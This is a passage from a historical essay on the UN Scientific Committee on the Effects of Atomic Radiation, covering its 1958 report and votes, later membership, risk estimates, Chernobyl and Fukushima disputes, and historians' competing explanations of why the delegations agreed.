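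Sievert's account fits several of the votes. Sweden and Japan, like India, can hardly have voted as they did because they favored nuclear tests. Both opposed the Soviet draft in June, and in the autumn they joined Austria in sponsoring a resolution expressing hope that the Geneva talks on ending tests would succeed. Zorin did not accuse the committee's majority of getting the science wrong.

Sievert's account fits the Indian draft less well. India's statement about the source of contamination was factual, and the committee's main job was to collect facts about contamination, yet ten of the fifteen members did not support it. Since they had already accepted the underlying fact in chapter III, they were presumably arguing about how prominently to blame the tests, which neither science nor the terms of reference could settle. Sievert's word "mainly" allows for such a dispute, but he did not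 mention it.

The committee also sometimes gave advice. In the chapter on genetics, it concluded that exposure to radiation "should be reduced wherever possible", and that the benefits and hazards of medical and industrial procedures "should be carefully weighed". In 1956 it had told doctors to be careful with X-rays. The limits of its task seem to have become a problem only over a source of radiation that governments were quarrelling about.

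The majority had a reasonable answer to this charge. Asking doctors to weigh benefits and hazards leaves the decision to them, much as the last sentence of paragraph 54 leaves the decision on weapons to governments. Demanding an immediate end to tests would have been a different kind of advice, because someone would first have had to weigh the benefits and hazards of testing. The committee had no military experts and no evidence on security, so it could not do this itself.

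It is hard to tell whether the scientists found this argument persuasive or merely useful, because so many of them voted as their governments would have wished. No scientist from a Western ally voted for the Soviet draft. Scientists outside the committee were less clearly divided by country. In January 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling had given the United Nations a petition to end nuclear tests, signed by more than 9,000 scientists, many of them from Western countries. Governments could have produced the committee's split without telling anyone how to vote, since a government that tested bombs was unlikely to nominate a scientist who had signed the petition.

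In December, nobody asked the Assembly to rule on what the terms of reference allowed. Arthur Lall of India said there was no need to restate them because resolution 913 (X) defined them very comprehensively, and Zorin called them "fully adequate". The United States, France and the Soviet Union all backed a resolution, co-sponsored by India, that continued the committee's work on the same terms, so each delegation could keep its own interpretation of them. Debating the wording would have reopened the argument over tests, and one side would probably have lost.

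### Was the report unanimous?

The description is accurate for the vote on the whole report. All fifteen delegations approved the report, including those whose drafts had lost, and neither Zorin nor Lall withdrew that approval in December. The description is also fair for the scientific chapters, as long as readers remember how wide the agreed ranges were.

Zorin called paragraph 54 the text of the majority, so the Soviet delegation clearly did not regard it as its own. It objected that the paragraph did not go far enough. No delegation is on record as denying that an end to contamination from nuclear explosions would benefit health, which was a substantial point of agreement for a committee that included all three nuclear powers. The members were divided on whether to add that tests must stop. Newspaper readers who learned only that the report was unanimous could have missed this division,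 but the report printed the rejected drafts and each country's votes beneath the paragraph on page 41.

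## 1959 to 2026: the committee after its first report

The footnotes under paragraph 54 had let the Soviet Union and India disagree with the majority and still sign the 1958 report. By the time the committee wrote its second comprehensive report, governments were testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere again. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and on 30 October it exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, the largest ever tested. The United States resumed atmospheric tests in the Pacific the following April. A call for an immediate halt would now have applied to Soviet tests too.

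The members nevertheless went further in their 1962 report than in paragraph 54. They wrote that nothing could effectively prevent the harm from worldwide fallout, and that a final end to nuclear tests would therefore benefit present and future generations. The new sentence, like the rejected Soviet draft, covered the tests themselves and not just the contamination they caused. But it was still a judgement about health, since it set no date and made no demand on any government.

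It is harder to establish whether any delegation objected to the sentence than it is for paragraph 54, where the committee printed each country's votes. The sentence may have been easier to accept because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a test ban since late 1958 and all three publicly favoured one in principle. Their 1963 treaty ended their atmospheric tests. Neither France nor China signed it. France, a member of the committee, continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China, which was not then a member, did so from 1964 to 1980.

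### From fifteen members to thirty-one

The General Assembly has enlarged the committee four times.

| Year of decision | New members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | The original fifteen | 15 |
| 1973 | West Germany, Indonesia, Peru, Poland, Sudan | 20 |
| 1986 | China | 21 |
| 2011 | Belarus, Finland, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain, Ukraine | 27 |
| 2021 | Algeria, Iran, Norway, United Arab Emirates | 31 |

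Britain had argued in 1955 that geography should not dominate the choice of members, but by 1973 it was part of the procedure. The President of the Assembly appointed the five new members after consulting the chairmen of the UN's regional groups, according to UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation* (1977). Both German states had joined the United Nations that September, but only West Germany got a seat on the committee. With Poland, the Soviet bloc had three of the twenty seats, and the Western allies, counted narrowly, had seven.

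The government in Beijing took over China's place in the United Nations in 1971 but did not join the committee, which had been closed to it in 1955, for another fifteen years. On 3 December 1986 the Assembly set a maximum of 21 members and invited China (UNSCEAR, 1994). The limit left room for exactly one more country, so the Assembly did not have to choose between candidates. China had announced that March that it would hold no more tests in the atmosphere. The committee had therefore assessed the fallout from all of China's atmospheric tests without a Chinese delegate.

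By 1994 the committee's members could compare studies from six countries of cancer in areas of high and low natural radiation, and the largest study was Chinese. None of the studies found a statistically significant link between natural radiation and cancer.

After the Cold War, Russia kept the Soviet seat and Slovakia took over Czechoslovakia's. The countries that joined in 2011 and 2021 first sent observers. In October 2019, for example, the Assembly's Fourth Committee, which now deals with UNSCEAR, approved a text inviting Algeria, Iran, Norway and the United Arab Emirates to send one scientist each to the next session. This gave members some chance to see whether a candidate could contribute before it took part in decisions.

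In 1955 the United States had opposed a larger committee as unwieldy. By 2019 much of the worry was about money. The same text included a request that the Secretary-General strengthen support for the committee, given the higher costs of any further enlargement, but "within existing resources", the United Nations reported. Gillian Hirth of Australia, who chaired the committee, noted that only 25 of the 27 members had attended that year's session.

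The present membership includes more rival states than the original one. Twelve of the 31 members belong to NATO, including Poland and Slovakia, whose seats once belonged to the Soviet bloc. India and Pakistan are both members, as are the United States and Iran. Seven of the world's nine nuclear-armed states are members, all except Israel and North Korea.

### What the members came to agree about cancer

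Groups of specialists from the national delegations still did most of the committee's work in the 1970s, according to UNSCEAR. But they now started from working papers by the secretariat, with preliminary reviews by a small scientific staff and consultants whom the Secretary-General appointed. The governments' specialists thus decided what to conclude from evidence prepared in large part by people the United Nations had chosen. The officers came from both blocs. M. Klímek of Czechoslovakia chaired the session that finished the 1977 report, with a West German vice-chairman and an Indian rapporteur.

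Nuclear explosions had become one subject among several, alongside power stations, medical radiation, consumer products that contain radioactive material, and human activities that increase people's exposure to natural sources. In 1958 the members had worried most about inherited damage and had hesitated to say whether small doses cause leukaemia. In 1977 they wrote that the most important late effect of low doses on exposed people was an occasional cancer. They relied heavily on studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whom researchers had followed for almost 30 years. Only cancer had raised the death rate among the survivors who had received radiation. The members still needed animal experiments to assess inherited damage.

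The members also became willing to publish a single working figure for the risk. In 1994 UNSCEAR estimated that a dose of one sievert, the modern unit equal to 100 rem, would eventually kill 11 per cent of the people who received it through solid tumours and 1 per cent through leukaemia. Its 1988 estimates were 10 per cent and 1 per cent. Most of the evidence came from bomb survivors who had received their whole dose at once, and the members thought the risk per sievert was smaller at low doses, so they halved the figures. This gave 6 per cent per sievert from the new estimates and 5 per cent from the old. Other ways of projecting the survivors' future cancers gave 4 to 6 per cent, so the members kept 5 per cent.

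In the 1958 working paper, the experts had assumed about 23 leukaemia cases per million people per rem if there was no threshold. The later leukaemia estimate of one per cent per sievert, halved for low doses, comes to 50 deaths per million per rem, roughly twice as many. The greater change was the addition of solid tumours, which now made up eleven twelfths of the total risk.

The members called 5 per cent a "nominal" value and wrote that studies of human populations could not detect statistically significant effects at low doses. A scientist who suspected a threshold could still accept the figure as a cautious convention for planning. The agreement was much more precise than in 1958, when the estimates ran from zero to thousands of cases, but it did not require members to believe that a very small dose had been shown to cause cancer.

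### What governments had kept secret

The quality of the committee's agreed estimates depended on its data, and some of the most important data arrived decades late. Between 1948 and 1951, a Soviet plant in the Urals that made plutonium for bombs released radioactive waste into the Techa River. In 1994 UNSCEAR described a study of 28,000 people exposed there that found some evidence of extra leukaemia. It also reported the first findings on workers in the Soviet atomic programme who had accumulated doses of several sieverts over a number of years. Those with the highest doses had clearly more cancer than expected.

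The Soviet Union had been on the committee since the beginning, but it kept the Techa releases secret until it was close to collapse. It also kept secret the explosion of a waste tank at the same plant in September 1957, while the committee was preparing its first report. The explosion contaminated a large area of the Urals. Nine months later the Soviet delegation signed the report, in which the members called the doses from waste and accidents negligible. That may have been true as a world average, but it was badly wrong for the people downwind and downstream. If the Soviet scientists knew, they may not have been free to correct it, and their colleagues could not discover the error from the reports that governments had sent in.

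The American record also remains incomplete. The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and access to its archives is still in dispute, according to Fakti.bg's *ООН призова САЩ за повече помощ за Маршаловите острови заради ядреното наследство* (2026). A UN report recommended that Washington open more of them. In 2024 the United States spent $10 million on improving access to papers it had already declassified, but not on declassifying more.

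State nomination gave the committee contact with the governments that held such secrets, but no way to find out what a government had left out.

### Chernobyl

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986 spread fallout over much of Europe, with the heaviest contamination in Ukraine and Belarus, then both Soviet republics. This time the Soviet Union could not hide the accident, and it gave the committee a good deal of information. Soviet doctors led by Angelina Guskova described the patients with acute radiation sickness, and the committee printed their account in its 1988 report. Measurements from many other countries let the members calculate doses across the northern hemisphere. They estimated the collective dose (the average dose multiplied by the number of people) at about 600,000 person-sieverts.

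At 5 per cent per sievert, that collective dose would mean some 30,000 deaths, spread over decades and among hundreds of millions of people. The members had agreed on the dose and on a nominal risk, and they had made calculations of this kind for fallout in 1958, but they did not adopt the figure of 30,000 as a finding on Chernobyl. In their 2008 report they expressly declined to project the number of victims from low doses because they considered the uncertainties unacceptable.

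In *Chernobyl's hidden legacy*, the historian Brown (2017) argues that the UN bodies overlooked much of the harm. She found hundreds of medical reports from the late 1980s in Ukrainian and Belarusian archives, in which doctors described more anaemia, miscarriages, birth defects, and diseases of the immune, nervous and digestive systems. In one heavily contaminated part of northern Ukraine, they recorded upper respiratory diseases in 80 per cent of the children they examined in 1988. The Belarusian reports were marked "for office use only", and doctors could not freely exchange their findings between districts or republics.

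Her best-documented case concerns thyroid cancer in children, which radioactive iodine can cause. In 1989 the Soviet leadership asked foreign experts to assess the effects on health, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed. Fred Mettler, an American delegate to UNSCEAR, led the medical section of the IAEA's team. In 1990 Soviet doctors gave him slides from 20 children with thyroid cancer in three provinces. Before the accident, all of Ukraine had had eight or nine cases a year. Mettler had the slides checked in the United States, and the diagnosis proved correct. He mentioned them in the IAEA project's 1991 report, but also wrote that there was "no clear pathologically documented evidence of an increase in thyroid cancer".

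The two statements can both be true, because a count of cases does not by itself show an increase. But such cases had been so rare that twenty should have alarmed the team more than they did. In 1992 Keith Baverstock of the World Health Organization and Belarusian scientists published evidence in *Nature* of an epidemic. Scientists from American, Japanese and international institutions replied that doctors might be finding more cancers only because they were looking harder. Brown writes that the World Health Organization and the IAEA accepted only in 1996 that radiation from the accident was the most likely cause.

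UNSCEAR was also slow to accept the reports of thyroid cancer. In 1994, two years after the articles in *Nature*, the members wrote that they were aware of the reports and would examine them later. They had some scientific reason for doubt, because radioactive iodine then appeared to be three to five times less effective than external radiation at causing thyroid cancer. They also noted that children might be more sensitive than adults and that this needed more study. In the 2000 report, they accepted that there had been about 1,800 cases of thyroid cancer in people exposed as children.

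Brown blames the delay for practical harm. The IAEA project had recommended an end to resettlement from the most contaminated areas, and the planned move of 200,000 people slowed drastically. Donors held back from a $646 million relief programme that would have included the kind of large, long-term study that Giovanni Silini, then UNSCEAR's secretary, had called for in August 1986. In 1993 his successor, Burton Bennett, recommended suspending the UN's Chernobyl relief programmes as unnecessary. Most of this evidence concerns the IAEA, not the committee as a whole. But Mettler and Bennett both held positions in UNSCEAR, and the two bodies clearly drew on the same small group of experts.

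Her case for the other illnesses is weaker. Officials in Moscow and the health ministries accepted that illness had increased, but attributed it to fear of radiation and to mass medical checks that found diseases otherwise missed. She answers that censorship kept maps of the contamination from local doctors, and that so many staff had fled that clinics were more likely to miss illness than to overcount it. She adds that doctors in districts of Rivne province that were officially clean until late 1989 had reported the same rise as districts already classed as contaminated. This is good evidence that the doctors were not just seeing what they expected, but it does not show that radiation was the cause, because poor food, poverty and the upheaval of the late Soviet years could have affected all these districts.

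A study meets the standards the committee set out in 1994 if it has reliable diagnoses, a suitable comparison group, long enough follow-up, well-measured doses and some control for other causes. Ordinary clinic reports seldom have all of these. Jim Smith, a British environmental scientist who has worked on Chernobyl for years, objected on related grounds that Brown's later book on the accident neglected much of the published research. Brown asks for new studies of the non-cancerous diseases and does not claim that the archives have already proved their cause. Her request is reasonable, though such studies would be very hard to do so long after the accident.

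Chernobyl tested the committee in a different way from 1958. Officials in Moscow and leading Western radiation scientists were often on the same side of the dispute, and the doctors who disagreed with both worked in provincial Soviet clinics. A committee of rival governments can correct a bias that only one bloc has, but it protects much less against a mistake that experts in both blocs are inclined to make. Belarus and Ukraine had held their own UN seats since 1945, so the 1955 resolution formally allowed them to send the committee their own reports. As parts of the Soviet Union they had little freedom to do so, and neither joined the committee until 2011.

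### The budget crisis of 2002

The committee's next crisis was over money. Its budget for 2002 and 2003 was $674,000, about half what it had been a decade earlier, according to Physics Today's *Radiation Assessment at Risk* (2002). It had to cancel its annual session in spring 2002. The allowance for consultants' travel and fees had fallen from $180,000 to $52,000 by 2000–01, and it then fell by half. The secretariat could hardly prepare the working papers without that money.

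Zbigniew Jaworowski, the Polish representative, believed that the committee was being punished for daring to report in 2000 that there were practically no adverse effects among people exposed to Chernobyl radiation, and no genetic effects in the children of the Japanese bomb survivors. He did not mention the thyroid cancers. Norman Gentner, the committee's scientific secretary, blamed general savings at the United Nations and the fact that his post had been vacant during the budget negotiations.

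The dates support Gentner's account. Five sixths of the cut in the consultants' allowance had already happened by the 2000–01 budget, which the United Nations would have settled before the 2000 report came out. This does not rule out later ill will. The committee had poor relations with the United Nations Environment Programme, through which it gets its money, and one comment was that "a divorce would help". At the end of 2002 the General Assembly urged the programme to review and strengthen the committee's funding, and the scientists met again in January 2003.

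In *UNSCEAR Back on the Job*, Jaworowski (2003) attacked the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. He argued that this assumption had lost credibility, that low doses might even be beneficial, and that the system of radiation protection built on the assumption would collapse. These claims went much further than anything the committee had agreed. In 1994 its members had accepted that a small dose can stimulate repair in some cells, but had found no evidence that this reduces cancer in people.

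Jaworowski's letter illustrates what consensus on the committee means. He had been its rapporteur in the 1970s and had taken part in its work for decades while holding views that many colleagues rejected. He could sign reports that left some room for his position and argue for the rest of it in a journal. He also welcomed his colleagues' growing reluctance to use collective dose, the quantity behind the figure of 30,000 deaths.

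### Fukushima and the Belgian delegation

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. In May 2013 UNSCEAR announced that the radiation had caused no immediate health risks and was unlikely to affect health in the long term. Outside critics attacked the statement at once. According to IPS's *U.N. Downplays Health Effects of Nuclear Radiation*, Helen Caldicott, an Australian doctor and campaigner, called it "ridiculous" and said many people had suffered acute radiation illness.

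Her objections were not strong. The doses the Japanese public received were far too low to cause acute radiation sickness. She also blamed a 1959 agreement that, in her view, let the IAEA control the World Health Organization's research on nuclear accidents. UNSCEAR is a separate body that answers to the General Assembly, so the agreement could not explain its findings.

Criticism from within the committee was more awkward. Belgian press reports that summer said members of Belgium's delegation had objected that the draft was too reassuring. It is unclear how far the final text, which the committee released in April 2014, met their objections. Belgium stayed involved despite the quarrel. Its diplomats have since introduced the Assembly's yearly resolution on the committee, and a Belgian, Sarah Baatout, is now the chair.

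The episode shows a limit of the minority statements the committee used in 1958, which recorded the views of whole delegations. If scientists within a delegation disagree, the country still has only one representative, and the losing side may have nowhere to publish its view except in a newspaper.

Fukushima later divided governments as well. After Japan began releasing treated water from the site into the Pacific in August 2023, China called in the Fourth Committee that October for long-term monitoring of the ocean. Japan's delegate replied that her country was already monitoring the water and had found no anomalies. The delegates still approved that year's resolution on UNSCEAR without a vote, the United Nations reported. China was disputing Japan's actions, which it could do without challenging UNSCEAR's right to assess the results.

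### Russia and Ukraine on the same committee

Russia and Ukraine had both been members of UNSCEAR for more than ten years when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Their conflict had begun in 2014, but both still supported the same resolution on UNSCEAR in 2019. Australia, Belarus, Canada and Russia drafted it, and UN General Assembly records list Ukraine among the countries that added their names. The invasion ended some of this cooperation, and by 2024 Belgium was introducing the resolution alone. Russia and Belarus still joined as additional sponsors, alongside Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, France and Germany, according to the General Assembly.

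The Fourth Committee approved the 2024 text without a vote. Canada's delegate, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said that UNSCEAR had kept its consensus support "in an increasingly divided world", according to the United Nations. The UN General Assembly had also adopted its resolutions on UNSCEAR without a vote in December 1995 and December 2015.

The same governments could not agree on a resolution about Chernobyl. In December 2025 Ukraine proposed a text that used the Ukrainian spelling, Chornobyl, and expressed concern about a Russian drone's damage to the protective arch over the ruined reactor. Belarus proposed restoring the Russian spelling and deleting several paragraphs, but the Assembly rejected those changes by 58 votes to 16, with 61 abstentions, the United Nations reported. The Assembly then adopted Ukraine's text with 97 votes in favour and 39 abstentions. The United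 States, Russia and China voted against it, according to Babel's *The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the Chornobyl disaster*.

Resolutions on technical bodies in the nuclear field can still go to a vote. In November 2025 the Assembly had to vote on its resolution about the IAEA's annual report, which passed by 146 to 2 with one abstention, according to a United Nations list. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and has a role in disputes over weapons programmes and over Ukrainian power stations under Russian occupation. UNSCEAR inspects nothing and sets no limits, so governments have less to fear from its work.

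Consensus on the yearly resolution is also weak evidence that governments accept the committee's findings. The text mostly asks for money and staff and welcomes the committee's plans, so a government can let it pass without endorsing, or even reading, the scientists' latest estimates. Sponsorship is a slightly better sign of interest. UN General Assembly records show that China and Russia both sponsored the drafts of 2006 and 2010. The United States is not among the listed sponsors for those years or for 2019.

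### The United States, China and the committee in 2025 and 2026

The United States withdrew from the Human Rights Council in 2025, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered its withdrawal from 66 organisations, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change but not UNSCEAR. UNSCEAR's low public profile and small budget may have helped keep it off the list. Agreement with its science is a less likely reason, because in Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 Trump had called the no-threshold model of radiation risk flawed and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider relying on it.

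When the Fourth Committee discussed UNSCEAR on 22 October 2025, *EU Statement* (2025) commended the scientists on behalf of the European Union's members and other countries, including Ukraine. Speaking for Japan in the same debate, Iriya (2025) praised their independent and evidence-based research in *Statement by Mr. IRIYA Takayuki*. Neither speech shows what the American, Russian or Chinese governments thought.

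The debate of 21 October 2026 is better evidence about all three governments. The Fourth Committee adopted that year's draft by consensus, according to VietnamPlus' *Rayonnements ionisants*, so none of the three insisted on a vote. The full Assembly normally takes up such texts in December. All three countries still belong to UNSCEAR, but membership does not guarantee that they send scientists to every session, as the two absences in 2019 showed.

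The scientists have also continued to agree on estimates. In a recent report on the public's exposure to radiation, they put the world average dose from natural sources at about 3.0 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year, up from their 2008 estimate of 2.4, according to 24.KG's *Природный радиационный фон — главный источник облучения населения в мире*. They attributed the increase to better data and methods, not to any rise in radiation. Radon, a similar gas called thoron, and their decay products account for about 1.8 millisieverts of the total.

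The report also covers places that governments once quarrelled over. Around Chernobyl, people now receive from a few hundredths of a millisievert to several millisieverts a year. In the towns near Fukushima that were never evacuated, the highest doses are about 0.3 millisieverts a year, a tenth of the natural average. At former American, French and Soviet test sites, yearly doses are generally well below the natural level. These are mostly questions of measurement, which the delegations had found easier to agree on even in 1958, and the figures do not establish how many people the earlier doses harmed.

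The members' governments have praised the committee's work but struggled to fund it. In 2024 the chair told the Fourth Committee about budget cuts and delayed evaluations. Two years later the countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations were still worried about financial and operational difficulties, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam reaffirms ASEAN support for UN radiation scientific committee*. The 2026 resolution provides for reorganising the committee's support arrangements, which members had already complained about in 2002, and for reviewing whether to add more members to the current 31.

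## Competing explanations of why the delegations agreed

Most scientists who took part in the committee's early work thought the delegations agreed because they kept to science. Historians have been more skeptical, and have looked at what the American, British and Soviet governments wanted from a report on fallout and at who supplied the measurements. The two groups are partly answering different questions, since a delegate who remembered an argument about bone marrow did not necessarily know why governments had designed the committee as they did.

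### The participants' account

Rolf Sievert put this view most directly when he told the UN General Assembly in December 1958 that the harmony on the committee was "due no doubt to the strictly scientific nature of the discussions". James Barco, for the United States, also spoke of scientific harmony. Ray Appleyard, the committee's secretary, thought the real arguments had been between physicists and biologists. When the committee turned fifty, Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, still called its reports "impartial, dispassionate and scientific", according to UN News' *UN committee that seeks to make world safe from radiation celebrates 50th*.

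Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager (2025), in *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation*, call Blix's praise hyperbolic. They argue that the nuclear powers often classified critical information and that people exposed to radiation usually had little or no say in how experts judged the risk. Both are fair objections to the word "impartial". But their book is mainly about the IAEA, and neither point shows that Soviet and American delegates failed to persuade each other at the blackboard.

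Scientists who discussed the same evidence without representing their governments provide a better test. If scientific discussion were enough, they should have agreed at least as easily. Higuchi's *Political Fallout* reports that geneticists in the United States and the Soviet Union used the uproar over the Bikini test to explain the danger of genetic damage, but they had no institution behind them and could not reach a consensus. The American and British national reviews of June 1956 had institutional backing. They reached similarly reassuring conclusions about genetic damage but disagreed strongly about the cancer risk from strontium-90.

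Those reviews came from two close allies. Two years later UNSCEAR's members, who included Soviet, Indian and Japanese scientists, faced the same disagreement. They did not resolve it either, and signed a text that left open whether small doses cause leukaemia. Frank discussion probably does explain why they could agree on measurements and work together pleasantly, but they had not persuaded one another about leukaemia when they signed.

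Any delegation could have had its dissent printed, but none used this right against a scientific estimate, which supports the participants' explanation. If governments had been dictating the science, at least one would probably have wanted a dissenting footnote in the chapters on leukaemia or inherited damage.

### Negotiation inside one country

The historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin has shown that the American review, despite its reputation for independence, came out of careful negotiation between scientists at the National Academy of Sciences, the Atomic Energy Commission and Britain's Medical Research Council. He describes the consensus behind it as fragile, and some of the scientists involved later became disaffected.

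American diplomats used the academy's reputation. By August 1956 the US State Department's *Critique of the Report of the National Academy of Sciences* (1956) had gone to every American embassy. It begins with the scientists' relationship to the government and points out that the academy is not a government organisation. Less than a year earlier, the United States had insisted that the UN's committee be a governmental body, so Washington evidently saw advantages in both arrangements.

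The academy review that Hamblin describes had no Soviet authors, and governments did not nominate its members as national representatives, but the members still had to bargain to produce a common text. Experts who have to sign one document about an uncertain risk will probably bargain over it wherever they come from, so signs of negotiation in UNSCEAR's report are weak evidence that the Cold War distorted the science.

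### Diplomacy and surveillance

Nestor Herran, a historian of science, emphasises the role of governments. He traces fallout monitoring back to the late 1940s, when the superpowers began measuring radioactivity around the world for military surveillance. A government can use airborne debris to detect a rival's bomb test and learn something about how the bomb was built. A UN committee collecting fallout data was therefore entering a field in which governments already had secrets. *From unscare to UNSCEAR* (Herran 2013) describes diplomatic strategies and intelligence techniques for controlling both the debate inside the committee and its public image. Herran has also argued that some governments wanted to play down any joint effort to learn more about fallout, and that this shaped the committee's structure.

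The debate of December 1958 supports his point about structure. The Secretary-General had suggested widening the committee's work through, among other things, an international monitoring service and an international laboratory. Valerian Zorin told the UN General Assembly that these would only distract the committee and duplicate the work of other organisations. France also opposed new activities for the committee and proposed renewing its budget at the 1958 level. South Africa said that the committee should not become an operating agency. Shields Warren had taken the same position for the United States in June.

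These governments could all cite a real risk of duplication, since the IAEA and the World Health Organization were also working on radiation. But the Soviet Union and the United States both wanted a committee that read reports and took no measurements of its own, even though they openly disagreed about tests. A UN monitoring service would have given other countries an independent check on both of them.

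Governments' surveillance interests explain the kind of committee the delegates sat on better than they explain what the delegates agreed there. A government with such interests would want to keep samples and instruments under its own control, but it would have no particular reason to prefer one estimate of inherited damage to another. Herran also looks beyond government control, describing how the scientists' dealings with one another produced a transnational network that claimed to be objective and politically independent.

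Rentetzi's *The Politics of Radiation Protection* (2022) similarly calls radiation protection within the UN system "a multinational diplomatic endeavor". This accurately describes how governments set up UNSCEAR, but it is too general to test as an explanation of the 1958 report, because diplomacy can produce deadlock as easily as agreement.

### Public trust and delay

Soraya Boudia, another historian, sees such expertise largely as a tool of political leaders. In her account, they used UNSCEAR and similar bodies to restore public trust, and UNSCEAR served to delay the test ban that activists were demanding.

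The American government certainly had a motive. After the Bikini test, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission said the fallout was "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way". Lindee and colleagues use his statement as an example of a long campaign of reassurance by the commission, whose officials feared that public alarm would undermine national security and routinely compared fallout with natural radiation. When scientists who had worked closely with the commission began to challenge it, it attributed their dissent to emotionalism. The commission could expect the public to believe the comparison more readily if it came from the United Nations.

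The testing powers got the comparison with medical X-rays that they had wanted. The IAEA's list of UNSCEAR's achievements still begins with the importance of medical exposure.

There was also plenty of delay. The nuclear powers exploded more than a hundred devices between the committee's founding and its first report, and for much of that time a minister could tell critics that the scientists had not finished. Whether the committee caused the delay is less clear. In December 1955 the General Assembly declined to adopt India's proposal for negotiations on suspending tests, and the majority behind that decision would have existed without a scientific committee.

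Boudia's explanation fits the sponsors' hopes in 1955 better than the result in 1958. The American mission in New York expected the report to strengthen opposition to tests, which is not what a report designed to reassure should do. A Western plan for delay also doesn't explain why the Soviet delegation signed. Moscow was publicly demanding an immediate end to tests and had no obvious reason to sign a document meant to postpone it. Moscow must have thought the report would help its own case.

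### Western data and the challenge to it

Higuchi's account covers more of the evidence because it includes the actions of both sides. He argues that the United States and Britain sponsored a purely technical committee to keep fallout separate from the question of a test ban, then used their superior research resources to guide its work towards a reassuring conclusion. Their leadership weakened as scientists from other countries, especially Japan and the Soviet Union, challenged them.

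The Japanese challenge concerned highly contaminated rice that scientists had found in Japan. According to Higuchi, the discovery fitted a wider picture of Asians as the victims of a nuclear-armed West. In the Soviet Union, a coalition of physicists and geneticists helped the government's campaign for a test ban. These scientists also opposed the followers of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics and had the backing of Soviet leaders. Fallout gave the coalition a politically welcome reason to talk about genes and mutations.

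The texts by the committee and its experts show both parts of this story. Barco could say that the doses in chapter VII closely matched the American academy's, so Western science had kept its lead on that subject. But the working paper also included a separate, much higher dose for people who lived on rice, although a world average would have been simpler and more comfortable for the testing powers.

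The Soviet geneticists' position also helps explain why the delegations could agree that even the smallest doses of radiation cause inherited damage. The Soviet government could use the finding against American tests, and Soviet geneticists could use it against Lysenko. Most Western geneticists had believed it for decades. Scientists had no such shared view on whether the smallest doses cause leukaemia, and the members left that question open.

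Japan's rice measurements weakened the Western case, yet its delegate voted against the Soviet draft of paragraph 54. The Japanese evidently treated disputing American assurances about fallout as a separate decision from voting with the Soviet Union.

### Which causes were decisive

These accounts combine several causes: the narrow terms of reference, state nomination, the Western majority, professional networks and each power's interest in a report it could cite. The causes are hard to separate because all were present in 1958, but each would have left different evidence if it had been the main one.

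The committee's narrow terms of reference do not seem enough to explain the agreement. If they had been decisive, the members would have quarrelled only at the edges of their task and agreed easily on everything inside it. The fight over paragraph 54 fits this fairly well, but the defeat of India's factual draft does not. Nor does the dispute over leukaemia, which was central to their task and which they could not settle. The American and British reviews of 1956 also had scientific tasks, yet they differed on strontium-90. Mostly excluding weapons policy must have made the discussions easier, but it could not resolve whether there is a threshold dose for leukaemia.

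State nomination does not look decisive, because scientists serving in a personal capacity also reached agreement. The International Commission on Radiological Protection chose its own members and agreed on exposure limits, and the American academy's panel produced a joint report. Nomination may have mattered more after the vote, because a government that had picked its own scientist could not easily call the findings biased. No government on the committee called them biased in December 1958. Moscow would probably have found an independently appointed world committee on fallout easier to dismiss, but there was no such committee to compare with this one.

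The Western majority kept the demand for an immediate end to tests out of the report, but it is difficult to trace much else to that majority. If it had also settled disputed scientific questions in the West's favour, one would expect to find Soviet dissents printed under those passages, but the only minority texts are under paragraph 54. Several statements that worried the American mission also survived into the final version.

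Some of the evidence for the role of professional networks predates UNSCEAR. Lindee and colleagues recount that American, British and Canadian experts at a 1949 conference in Chalk River, Canada, concluded that any level of radiation might carry some risk. In an interview for the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), the Swedish physicist Bo Lindell recalled that close contact with Dan Beninson of Argentina influenced both men while Lindell was developing the idea of dose commitment, the total dose that a release of radioactivity will eventually deliver. UNSCEAR's experts calculated the harm from one year of testing in much the same way. Lindell and Beninson both later chaired the ICRP, and Beninson also served as UNSCEAR's secretary.

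But acquaintance does not seem to have been decisive. The British and American reviewers of 1956 knew each other better than almost any other two groups in the field, yet they were not the first to agree about strontium-90. Nor were the Soviet delegates the odd ones out on the science, although they had not been at Chalk River. Herran treats the network as growing out of the scientists' work together, which suggests that in 1958 it was as much a result of the agreement as a cause. By the time of Chernobyl the network was well established, and it probably explains much more about the committee's conduct then.

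The remaining explanation is that each power wanted a report it could cite. If so, delegations should have fought hardest over sentences they could use directly in negotiations, and governments should have quoted the report selectively. Both happened. The only paragraph with recorded votes was the one that bore most directly on a test ban. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* similarly argues that governments in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change try to alter the shared understanding of climate change in ways that strengthen their bargaining position, so the panel's reports are political agreements as well as summaries of the science.

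This explanation also has a weakness, since almost any long report contains something for everyone to quote. It must also explain why the American scientist signed in June when the Americans had thought in May that the draft would hurt them. The most likely reason is that refusing would have looked worse. The United States had proposed the committee, supplied much of its evidence and told the public that the facts would be reassuring, so it needed to be seen accepting the findings even if it disliked some of them.

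Governments' interest in agreement best explains why they were willing to have their scientists sign, but none of the five explanations accounts for how the scientists found wording they could all sign. The committee's working habits seem more important there. Members talked off the record, gave ranges where they could not agree on a number, and let a defeated delegation print its own text. Agreement would have been much harder to reach if the committee had needed a single figure for leukaemia.

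### The Geneva Conference of Experts

On 1 July 1958, less than three weeks after UNSCEAR adopted its report, another group of government-chosen scientists from both blocs met in Geneva. They had to work out whether anyone could detect secret nuclear tests if governments agreed to stop testing. The comparison with UNSCEAR is unusually close because both groups met that summer, under the same governments, and dealt with nuclear explosions.

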